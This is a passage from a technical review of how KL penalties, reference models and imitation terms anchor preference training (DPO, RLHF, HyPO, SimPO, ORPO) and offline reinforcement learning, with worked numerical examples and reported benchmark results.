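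RLHF avoids this because it computes the penalty on the policy's own samples. A policy that maximizes the learned reward minus the penalty must score at least as well as the reference, whose penalty is zero. If learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the policy can gain at most $2R$ over the reference, so its KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$. Local coverage up to that distance is therefore enough. For both methods, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to the coverage limit times the reward's root-mean-square error on the reference's responses. RLHF's coverage limit is never larger than DPO's and may be much smaller.

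The contrast is weaker for real language models because they give every text some probability. DPO's KL divergence is therefore never infinite, although the global limit is astronomically large. Local coverage can be poor too. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the bound on the KL divergence is 20, so a response with a probability of 0.5 could be about $10^{17}$ times as likely as it is under the reference. For this reason, Song and colleagues suspect that RLHF cannot achieve a single-policy guarantee, and Huang and colleagues criticize KL on the same grounds.

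The theorem supports using fresh samples from the policy to make the anchor work, not to replace it. The RLHF it describes learns its reward from the same fixed comparisons as DPO and collects no new labels. Its only advantages over DPO are that its reward is bounded and that training measures the anchor's penalty on the policy's own samples.

### Experiments with fresh samples

Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, follows directly from this. It keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and adds a reverse KL penalty, estimated from responses that the current policy writes during training. Nobody judges these responses, so HyPO needs no reward model. The table shows results for Pythia models trained on Reddit summaries, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations for the win rates.

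| Model | Method | Win rate (GPT-4 as judge) | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% ± 2.5 | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% ± 2.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% ± 0.4 | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% ± 1.9 | 49.0 |

HyPO won more often than DPO while staying closer to the reference, though with only three runs the difference for the smaller model is uncertain. The gap in KL persisted through five passes of training. For general chat, the researchers trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. DPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it nearly unchanged at 8.09. HyPO's win rate on the summaries was still lower than those published for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, so measuring the penalty properly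 does not close the whole gap.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Google DeepMind, 2024) found a clear advantage for online methods and tested possible explanations one at a time. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the difference. The offline policies were better than the online ones at telling which of two responses was preferred, but worse at writing responses. This fits the finding that DPO's preference accuracy hardly tracks its win rate.

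This result counts against a simple version of the data argument, because it suggests that a better fixed dataset would not be enough. It is compatible with Song and colleagues' explanation of the gap by coverage if no realistic dataset comes close to global coverage, since a somewhat broader dataset would then still leave most of DPO's freedom in place. In online training, by contrast, the data follow the policy as it changes.

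According to Song and colleagues' summary, Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh sampling and losses that contrast good with bad responses have separate benefits, and that combining them works best in practice. In Yan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, pairs sampled from the model being trained also gave better results.

### Reweighting old data

If fresh samples are too expensive, developers can try to make old ones stand in for them. Importance weighting is the standard technique. Averaging a quantity over one distribution gives the same result as averaging it over another, provided each sample is weighted by the ratio of its two probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues apply this to DPO by multiplying the loss on each pair by

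$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

If the data was sampled from the reference and the reference gives every response some probability, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on pairs sampled from the current policy. The weighting also makes the squared term in DPO's loss act as a true reverse KL penalty, even when the policy has moved away from the reference. But the weights are ratios for whole responses and can be enormous, so a few pairs could dominate training. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weight, which reduces the noise but makes the estimate biased.

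They trained Llama-3.2-3B and compared the method with DPO and two anchored versions. The first column shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to the chosen answers in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, averaged over three runs. They trained the models for the benchmarks on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Helpful and Harmless | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
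| DPO+SFT | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

The weighting affected stability more than benchmark scores, where the differences are small. On the Reddit summaries with $\beta = 0.01$, where DPO and DPO+SFT peaked early, the weighted version maintained its win rate and its KL divergence levelled off at about 30.

It stopped because the recorded responses' weights shrink as training lowers their probabilities. If both responses in a pair have fallen to a tenth of their reference probability, the pair counts for one hundredth as much. Likelihood displacement therefore gradually shuts off the training that causes it, an effect Nguyen and colleagues compare to early stopping.

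However, importance weighting restrains the policy without adding new information. If the policy has moved probability to a response that the dataset doesn't contain, reweighting can't add that response to the loss. In the toy case, the policy that gives c 99% of the time and never gives b still has a weighted loss of zero. The theory also assumes that the data came from the reference policy, which is not true of UltraFeedback. Importance weighting seems best understood as another anchor, which works by giving little weight to pairs the policy is now unlikely to produce.

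### Losses with no reference model

Some popular methods drop the reference model, which might suggest that the anchor was never necessary. It helps to look at what the reference contributes to DPO in the first place. The loss on a pair can be written as

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - m\big), \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

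The reference model enters DPO's loss only through $m$, a single fixed number for each pair. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, replaces $m$ with the same constant for every pair and divides each log-probability by the length of the response. Removing the reference model removes little restraint on the policy, because DPO's loss never measured the policy's overall distance from it. SimPO also shares DPO's weakness in the toy case, where its loss approaches zero as b's probability does, no matter which responses gain the probability that b loses. Razin and colleagues extend their analysis of displacement to SimPO.

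Such a model stays near its starting point largely for reasons outside the loss. Training begins from a fine-tuned model, takes small steps and ends after a limited number of them. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in RLHF had the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier, so keeping the run short can itself anchor the model, but this anchor fails if training goes on too long.

ORPO, introduced by Hong, Lee and Thorne in the same year, does have an anchor in its loss. It combines fine-tuning and preference training in one stage by adding a comparison term to the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response. The term compares the odds $p/(1-p)$ of the two responses, where $p$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. If $p$ is 0.5 for both responses and the comparison term has a weight of 0.1, the SFT loss pushes up the preferred response's average log-probability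 ten times as hard as the comparison term does. The total upward push on the preferred response is then 11 times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one.

According to Chen and colleagues' analysis, a ratio that high tends to raise the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses when their gradients overlap strongly. That would protect the preferred response from displacement but could also make the rejected one more likely. Razin and colleagues leave open whether ORPO suffers from displacement. CPO, the translation method that dropped the reference model and did at least as well as DPO+SFT, also kept an SFT term. So the success of ORPO and CPO is evidence that preference optimization can work without a reference model, but not that it can work without imitation.

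### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, the model writes its own solutions, and a program checks the final answer or runs the code. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models, removes the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 also omits the penalty.

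Checkable rewards remove one of the two original reasons for the penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, but a program that compares final answers works equally well on a solution unlike any seen before, so an anchor has much less extrapolation error to guard against. If the policy drifts towards bad solutions, it samples them, they fail the check, and training lowers their probability.

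The other reason, that the policy may collapse onto a few responses, still applies. A model learns only from problems it sometimes solves. If it finds the right answer to a problem once in a thousand attempts and writes 16 solutions per round, 98% of rounds contain no success. Losing variety makes such rounds more common. *ProRL* (2025), which trained a small reasoning model for much longer than usual, therefore kept a KL penalty and found it useful for stability. It periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy, so the penalty slowed the policy's drift without setting a fixed limit on it.

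Recipes without the penalty usually still clip each update, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion relative to the policy that generated the sample. Clipping limits the size of each step but not the total distance the policy moves, much like an anchor that moves with the policy. These recipes show that a fixed anchor is unnecessary when samples are fresh and rewards can be checked, but DPO on a fixed dataset meets neither condition.

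### What fresh samples cost and leave uncorrected

Supporters of anchors can reply that most preference training happens offline for good reasons. Generating responses takes far more time than computing the probabilities of existing ones, and RLHF also has to run a reward model on each response. HyPO doesn't need a reward model, but it still has to sample responses. Human judgments are more expensive than a reward model's, and people can't rank new answers every few minutes as the policy changes. An SFT term adds almost no computation.

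The more serious objection is that fresh samples correct an overrated response only if the judgment of that response is right. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model fitted once to old comparisons scores every new response. If it overrates long answers, it will keep overrating them in every round. Gao and colleagues' policies generated new responses throughout training and still over-optimized. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the DeepMind study also found over-optimization in both online and offline methods, though the offline methods deteriorated more.

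New labels for the new responses would fix errors caused by a shortage of data, but not errors caused by annotators who prefer the wrong thing. If annotators consistently reward confident answers over accurate ones, the policy will learn that preference more precisely from a million new comparisons than it did from a thousand old ones.

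## What an anchor costs

An anchor keeps a policy away from answers that the data barely cover. Some of those answers are better than anything the reference policy usually gives, so the anchor also limits improvement. For the KL penalty, the size of this limit can be calculated from the exact solution of the objective.

### Rare answers, good and bad

Suppose a prompt has one correct answer, which the reference policy gives once in 10,000 attempts. The correct answer has a reward of 1 and every other answer has a reward of 0. Under the optimal policy, the correct answer's probability is

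$$\frac{0.0001\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.0001\,e^{1/\beta} + 0.9999}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000 and the policy gives the correct answer 69% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is 148 and the policy gives the correct answer 1.5% of the time. Doubling the penalty therefore turns a policy that is usually right into one that is almost always wrong, even though the reward contains no error. The probability of the correct answer passes 50% when $\beta$ falls to about 0.11. If the reference gave that answer once in a million attempts, $\beta$ would have to fall to about 0.07 for the probability to reach 50%.

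If the rare answer is a bad one that the reward model wrongly scores 1, the calculation is the same, because it doesn't depend on whether the score is right. If the prompt has one good and one bad rare answer, both get 41% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 1.4% with $\beta = 0.2$. No value of $\beta$ favours the good one, and neither does a stronger divergence. The mixed chi-squared penalty, which limits growth to about 11-fold at $\beta = 0.1$, would hold both answers to about 0.1%.

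Only further evidence can distinguish the two answers, but $\beta$ is the same whether an answer's score rests on one comparison or a thousand. Whether the penalty helps overall therefore depends on how often rare answers with high scores deserve them. When a program checks the answers, such answers nearly always deserve their scores, so the penalty mostly holds back good answers. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this objection about training for reasoning, where the KL penalty discourages a model from becoming more confident even when its answer is correct.

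In experiments with checkable answers, an anchor's effect on performance varies a great deal between tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared a KL penalty with replay in a model with half a billion parameters. Replay trains the model again on verified solutions it found earlier. On a task called MathIR, the model trained with a penalty of $\beta = 0.3$ found a correct solution within eight attempts 21% of the time, against 82% with replay. On a task called PantryPlan, the model with the same penalty scored 83%, against 80% with replay, and its solutions were much more varied. Staying close to the initial policy helped there because that policy's solutions were already varied.

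An anchor can also hinder training more as a run continues. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this kind of training stalls after a few hundred steps because the penalty for distance from a fixed reference eventually dominates the objective. ProRL periodically replaces the reference to address this.

### Faults that the reference already has

A KL penalty also tends to preserve whatever the reference does often, including its mistakes. Suppose the reference gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and every other answer has a reward that is higher by the same gap. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the harmful answer, initially 1 to 4, by $e^{-\text{gap}/\beta}$. The table shows the resulting probability of the harmful answer.

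| β | Reward gap 0.1 | Reward gap 0.5 | Reward gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.4% | 0.17% | 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 2.0% | 0.17% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 8.4% | 3.3% |

With a gap of 0.1, judges prefer a harmless answer only 52% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, a fault they notice this rarely still appears in one answer out of twelve, while one they clearly dislike almost disappears. If judges don't notice the fault at all, the gap is zero and its probability stays at 20%. Removing the penalty would not reliably fix this, because both answers would have the same reward.

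*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that biases of the base model can persist through RLHF, partly because that model often serves as both the starting point and the KL reference. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much the KL penalty contributes to the persistence.

Robots trained only to imitate can inherit faults from their demonstrations. For *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies*, Im, Kolobov and colleagues (2026) collected 50 successful demonstrations of each of four tasks from people operating a robot arm remotely. The operators hesitated, paused and made small corrections. Policies cloned from these recordings let go of objects too early, looped through the same movements, or froze while trying to align a part. Adding reinforcement learning to choose better actions within the range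 of the demonstrations made these failures less frequent.

### Minority preferences

When people disagree about which answer is better, the reference policy's bias toward one answer can outweigh their preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen even if the reward model represents those preferences perfectly. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy's odds of giving one answer over another are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer that answer.

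Suppose 40% of people prefer answer A and 60% prefer B, while the reference gives A nine times as often as B. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of A become $9 \times 0.4/0.6 = 6$, so the policy chooses A 86% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the preference odds are raised to the tenth power and A's share drops to 13.5%. A $\beta$ of about 0.16 would give exactly 40%, but a question with different reference odds would need another value. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference hardly ever gives one of the answers and the trained policy drops it as well. They show that replacing KL with another divergence of the same family doesn't remove the bias.

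They then sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models usually assigned nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one response, while the reward models were much less one-sided. This may reflect differences in length more than the models' preferences, since a text's probability shrinks with every token.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability, chosen so that the policy's odds match the reward model's. They still keep the KL term as an anchor for texts that are unlikely under the reference model, because the bonus alone does not produce natural language. For Llama-2-7B, the new objective reduced the average divergence between the policy's choices and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, but a considerable mismatch remained.

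Removing the anchor can threaten minority views too. Xiao and colleagues also prove that a policy trained with no penalty always gives a response with the highest reward, so if 51% of people preferred one response, the policy would always give it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes this collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which a KL penalty counteracts only if developers tune it carefully. Weakening the anchor to a skewed reference would replace the reference's bias with a bias towards the majority.

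### The best constraint for DPO

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) measured how the strength of the constraint affects DPO. They trained two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Tulu 2, on 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs with several values of $\beta$. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores for both models and, for Mistral, the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the better answer the higher probability.

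| β | Mistral score | Mistral pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Unusable output |

The best values of $\beta$ were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 that the developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 had used. Using 0.1 lowered Mistral's score by about two points and Tulu 2's by one. Setting $\beta$ too low did more damage, and halving it from its best value left Tulu 2 worse than with no DPO at all. The exact optimum is less certain, because Liu, Liu and Cohan kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which others have found to be a poor guide to quality.

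The ranking column shows the reference's influence directly. At $\beta = 0.1$, Mistral's implicit reward ranked 72% of pairs correctly, but its probabilities ranked only about half correctly. The two can disagree because the implicit reward measures change from the reference. If the reference makes the worse answer 1,000 times as likely as the better one, the better answer's implicit reward must be higher by more than $0.1 \times \log 1000$, about 0.69, before that answer becomes the more likely one. With $\beta = 0.01$, a difference of 0.07 is enough. Mistral ranked most pairs correctly at a setting where its answers had become worse, so correct ranking doesn't guarantee good writing.

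A smaller $\beta$ also produced extreme changes to a few tokens, especially the one that ends an answer, and the answers grew longer. Liu, Liu and Cohan conclude that constraining whole responses doesn't prevent large changes to individual tokens.

They also removed the reference from the loss and tuned $\beta$ again. Mistral then scored 12.84, with answers about twice as long as those of the best DPO model. ORPO, which has no reference model but does have an imitation term, scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, above the published Zephyr model's 13.42 but below DPO's 16.25. Some of the reported advantage of reference-free methods may therefore come from comparing them with DPO at too large a $\beta$.

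If a weak reference limits the policy, a stronger one might help. Two were tested, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 20.55 and 34.40 on their own. The table shows the best result with each.

| Reference | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Mistral gained four points from a reference built on the same base model, and its best $\beta$ rose from 0.01 to 1. With a $\beta$ that large, the loss on a pair is close to zero once the policy's log-odds for the better answer are a few units above the reference's, so training largely copies the reference's log-odds for each pair. The trained Mistral still scored slightly below that reference. Tulu 2 got worse with the same reference and gained only a little from the much stronger Llama model. The researchers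 suggest that a reference must resemble the model being trained, but they had no reliable way to measure resemblance beforehand.

### Tuning the anchor in offline reinforcement learning

In simulation, Im, Kolobov and colleagues varied the weight of a squared penalty from 0.01 to 300 on three robot tasks. Each task had its own best weight, and success rates dropped quickly on either side of it. Too little weight led to actions unlike any in the data, and too much turned the method into behaviour cloning. Searching for the best weight on a real robot means running policies that may break something.

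Their alternative needs no weight. A generative model learns to turn random inputs into actions resembling the recorded ones, and a second network learns which input leads to the best action. Performance stayed stable across the same range. Staying near the data still limits the method, because the second network can't produce good behaviour that the generative model hasn't learned.

Some tasks are less sensitive. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) tried cloning coefficients of 0.5, 5 and 10 and found that the choice mattered in some environments but not in others. These coefficients span a much narrower range, so the two results don't conflict.

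Even with the best weight, the anchor can limit performance. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves this for TD3+BC when the recorded actions are not the best ones. The value function is flat at the best action, so only the cloning term still acts on the policy there, pulling it towards the recorded action. Training therefore can't settle at the best action with any finite weight on the values.

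Under the proposed remedy, the policy imitates an action from a slowly updated copy of itself instead of the recorded action when, according to the critic, the copy's action lies in a better direction. This raised TD3+BC's score from 98.0 to 111.6 on a Hopper dataset containing expert and mediocre behaviour, but only by about a point, from 48.3 to 49.5, on mediocre HalfCheetah data. The replacement also relies on the critic's estimates, whose errors an anchor is supposed to guard against.

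*Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Chen, 2025) anchors the critic by adding a cloning penalty to its targets. The paper's analysis and tests indicate that stronger constraints widen the gap between learned and true values and lower performance. DPO has no separate critic, so this problem doesn't carry over directly.

Developers who can collect new data may loosen the anchor gradually. *ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) pretrained robot policies on fixed data, then trained them on new experience without access to the old data. With no KL penalty, performance collapsed early in this second stage. A fixed penalty prevented the collapse but could limit final performance, especially when the pretrained policy was weak. Reducing the penalty gradually to zero gave the best balance.

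Their theory bounds the total loss from anchoring. One term is the number of anchored steps multiplied by the pretrained reference policy's shortfall from the best policy, so each additional anchored step adds more to the bound when the reference is weak. The same reasoning doesn't justify using the schedule in DPO on a fixed dataset, because no new judgments arrive during training to make loosening the anchor safer.

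### When the penalty makes the problem trivial

A strong penalty can make learning look easier by changing what counts as success. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, prove that with a KL penalty, the data needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum grows roughly as $1/\epsilon$, instead of the usual $1/\epsilon^2$. But this optimum is the highest reward minus penalty, not the highest reward alone. They remark that under heavy regularization the best policy approaches the reference, which may already be accurate enough without any data.

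Closeness to the optimum of reward minus penalty can be misleading, because a policy can be close and still almost never answer correctly. In the example of the rare correct answer, the reference policy is correct once in 10,000 attempts, while a policy that always gave the correct answer would earn a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the highest achievable value of reward minus penalty is 0.0029. The reference policy achieves 0.0001, which is within 0.003 of that optimum.

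Hao and colleagues' first guarantee also contains a factor that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. For a one-step problem it is $e^{2/\beta}$, about $5\times10^8$ at $\beta = 0.1$. A stronger penalty shrinks the factor but moves the target closer to the reference. Their second algorithm removes the factor by using pessimistic value estimates. It keeps the same objective, so in this setting pessimism reduces the data needed without sacrificing more reward.

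### A reference that is confident without data

A penalty can also do harm when the reference policy's estimate of its own uncertainty is poor. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that learn by practice while a KL penalty keeps them close to a policy cloned from an expert. The cloned policy outputs a normal distribution over actions, with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. In states unlike the demonstrations, $\sigma_0$ should be large, because the clone has no information about what to do there. But in neural networks trained by ordinary cloning, $\sigma_0$ shrank towards zero in those states.

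The KL penalty contains the term

$$\frac{(\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the policy in training. If the means differ by 0.5, this term is 0.5 when $\sigma_0$ is 0.5, and 1,250 when $\sigma_0$ is 0.01. The gradient also grows in proportion to $1/\sigma_0^2$. The penalty is therefore strongest in unfamiliar states, where the clone's advice is worst. Rudner and colleagues confirmed this by fixing a reference's mean actions and reducing only its variance: gradients exploded, and learning slowed, became unstable or failed.

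They replaced the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares each new state with the recorded ones and becomes less certain as the resemblance weakens. The penalty then keeps the policy close to the expert in familiar states and leaves it free to explore elsewhere. In a simulated door-opening task, they compared several references that differed only in how they estimated variance. All had the same mean actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time by themselves. With the Gaussian process, the trained policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time. With variances from neural networks, including groups of networks designed to estimate uncertainty, its success rate never exceeded about 20%. Setting a minimum variance didn't solve the problem.

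The remedy takes more computation, raising the time for a training epoch on 15,000 recorded steps from 12 seconds to 47. Rudner and colleagues applied it to robot actions described by a few dozen numbers and did not test it on text. A language model's KL penalty should grow less sharply, because it increases only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. But a fine-tuned reference can still be overconfident on unfamiliar prompts, and the penalty would then discourage good answers only because the reference rarely gives them.

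## Whether an anchor hides a flawed reward

A policy that stays near good data can perform well even if its reward is wrong, so the flaw may go unnoticed until someone changes the data or loosens the anchor. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect by training offline learners on deliberately wrong rewards.

### Training on ruined rewards

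Li and colleagues kept the recorded states and actions but replaced the rewards in one of three ways: setting them all to zero, drawing each at random between 0 and 1, or reversing the sign of the true reward. They used 15 datasets from the D4RL robot tasks and 15 robot-arm tasks from another benchmark, Meta-World.

The experiments used about 16,000 agents, trained with five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, CQL and IQL are popular in practice, and Decision Transformer imitates recorded actions given a target score. The table shows ATAC's results on five D4RL datasets, always scored with the true reward. "Medium" data come from a mediocre policy, and "replay" data come from the many policies an agent went through while learning.

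| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The hopper's true reward favors moving forward and staying upright at each step, so the negated reward penalizes both. Yet on the hopper's medium data, ATAC did better with each ruined reward than with the true one, and far better than cloning. On the half-cheetah's mixed data, ATAC did much worse than cloning with every ruined reward.

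The effect of a ruined reward also depended on the algorithm. On the walker's medium data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1.2 and 14.5 with the ruined ones. In a Meta-World task where an arm inserts a peg, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and between 83% and 92% with the ruined ones, while cloning succeeded 58% of the time. IQL's success rate on the same task fell from 60% with the true reward to 11% with the negated one.

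Two choices in the set-up favoured the ruined rewards. For each dataset and reward, Li and colleagues picked the strength of pessimism that scored best under the true reward, so the true reward still had some influence. They also deleted the recorded steps in which the hopper or walker fell, but only when the rewards were wrong. When they tried the same deletion with the true reward, ATAC's score on the hopper's medium data rose from 84.8 to 88.1, still below the ruined rewards. On data from a hopper acting at random, it rose from 5.6 to 18.8, while the ruined rewards gave 18.4 to 30.5. Much of the ruined rewards' apparent advantage on the random data therefore came from the deletion.

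### Why staying in the data can be enough

Li and colleagues explain the result with a small grid world containing a key and some lava. The true reward is +1 for touching the key and −1 for touching the lava. Recording stopped early whenever the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic learner learned the same policy from all three ruined rewards, and that policy reached the key. Cloning failed because it also copied the bad routes.

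Suppose, as a simplification, that an episode lasts ten steps and the data contain two routes. One touches lava on step 3, and its record ends there. The other reaches the key on step 4 and stays there until the end. The negated reward gives +1 for touching lava and −1 for each step at the key, so on the recorded steps alone the lava route earns 1 and the key route earns −7.

A pessimistic learner must also assign values to the seven steps missing from the lava route. If it assumes −2 for each, it values the lava route at −13 and takes the key route. If it assumes only −1, it values the lava route at −6 and walks into the lava. The learner avoids the lava despite the wrong reward as long as the penalty for leaving the record exceeds about 1.14 per step.

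Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data over the long term a survival instinct. It helps here because the longest records are also the best, a property they call length bias. Most of the hopper and walker datasets have it because an episode ends when the robot falls. Every half-cheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so those datasets have no length bias. But nearly every way of staying within their expert data is good, which gives those data a different advantage.

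A length bias can also come from how researchers prepare the data. Li and colleagues marked success in Meta-World as the end of an episode, which let the learner treat success as a state that lasts forever. They note that the benchmark's original data generally lack this bias because every episode has the same length. Although the reward in these experiments no longer described the task, the episode endings still showed what counted as success.

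### The theorem and its warning

The theorem has three main conditions. The data must cover the best policy, and the algorithm must be pessimistic enough. The third condition, called positive data bias, is that any policy that stays within the data and comes close to maximizing the wrong reward must also be close to the best under the true reward. Under these conditions, the learned policy is nearly optimal and rarely leaves the data, with an error that shrinks as the dataset and the pessimism grow.

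The proof relies on the fact that a pessimistic algorithm does well under the recorded reward and under any reward that matches it on the data but is much lower elsewhere. One of these rewards heavily penalizes the policy for leaving the data, so the learner behaves as if it were constrained to stay within the data. The rest of the proof depends on positive data bias, which is a strong assumption. Nobody can check it from the recorded rewards alone, because it refers to the true reward.

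Li and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning is "doubly robust", meaning that it can succeed if either the reward is right or the data have a positive bias. They also warn that the bias can run against what the user wants, and then even the correct reward would not produce the right behaviour. One of their examples is social prejudice in the data, which relabelling the same records with a better reward may not remove.

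The theorem also implies that a learner trained only on safe states will mostly stay in safe states, provided a safe policy exists within the data. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated safety tasks by deleting every unsafe step before training. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine of them. On the four circling tasks, it reached 2.8 to 6 times the limit. The theorem assumes that training can find a policy that stays within the data, which may be difficult in practice.

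### Checking whether the reward made a difference

Since an anchored learner can score well with a meaningless reward, a good score does not show that its reward is right. Li and colleagues propose retraining with zero, random and negated rewards and taking the worst of the three true scores. If $J^*$ is the best achievable score and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is that worst result, their measure of data bias is

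$$\frac{J^*}{\max\big(J^* - J_{\text{worst}},\,0\big)}.$$

If an expert's score of 100 is taken as the best achievable, the value is $100/8.5$, or about 12, for the hopper's medium data and 1.7 for the half-cheetah's mixed data. A high value means that the data and the algorithm can produce good behaviour without a correct reward, so success on that dataset cannot confirm that the original reward was correct. It doesn't mean that the reward was wrong. The test also requires an independent measure of true performance, which people who are unsure of their reward may lack.

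Shin, Dragan and Brown had already found the problem in research on learning rewards from comparisons, in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), first released as the preprint *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021). They replaced the rewards in D4RL datasets with zeros or with each dataset's average reward, then compared the results with those from rewards learned from preferences. The table rescales their scores so that a random policy gets 0 and training on the true reward gets 100.

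| Dataset | Zero reward | Average reward | Reward learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 95 | 97 | 103 |
| Hopper, medium | 83 | 104 | 94 |
| Small maze | 10 | 13 | 94 |
| Medium maze | −11 | −16 | 86 |

A learned reward scores 94 on the hopper, but a constant reward scores higher, so the 94 is weak evidence that the learned reward is good. The same score in the small maze is good evidence, because uninformative rewards fail there. The maze data record trips to random destinations, so staying close to them does not indicate which destination the user wants. For their main tests, Shin and colleagues chose tasks where uninformative rewards lowered performance by at least 20%.

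Their algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, also shows how an anchored method can turn into plain imitation. It clones each recorded action with a weight of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{R - V(s)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $R$ is the total reward that followed, $V(s)$ is the average total from that state, and $\beta$ is a temperature setting. If all rewards are zero, every weight is 1 and the method is exactly behaviour cloning. With a constant positive reward, longer episodes have larger totals and therefore larger weights, so episode length again supplies information that the reward lacks.

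### DPO with false labels

DPO is less likely to hide reversed preferences in this way. A response is a single action, so a bad choice cannot lead to later steps outside the data. Both responses in a recorded pair are in the dataset, so staying close to the data favours neither. If someone reversed every label, DPO would push each pair in the wrong direction from the first training step. For a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the worse response over the better one by about 22,000.

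Adding an imitation term may not help when the labels are wrong. The cloning term in TD3+BC does not use the rewards, but the one in DPO+SFT imitates whichever response was labeled better, so a false label corrupts the anchor as well as the comparison. This does little harm if both responses are good. If the two are worth 0.9 and 0.8, imitating the worse one loses 0.1, but if they are worth 0.9 and 0.1, it loses 0.8. An anchor to the reference model's own responses would not depend on the labels.

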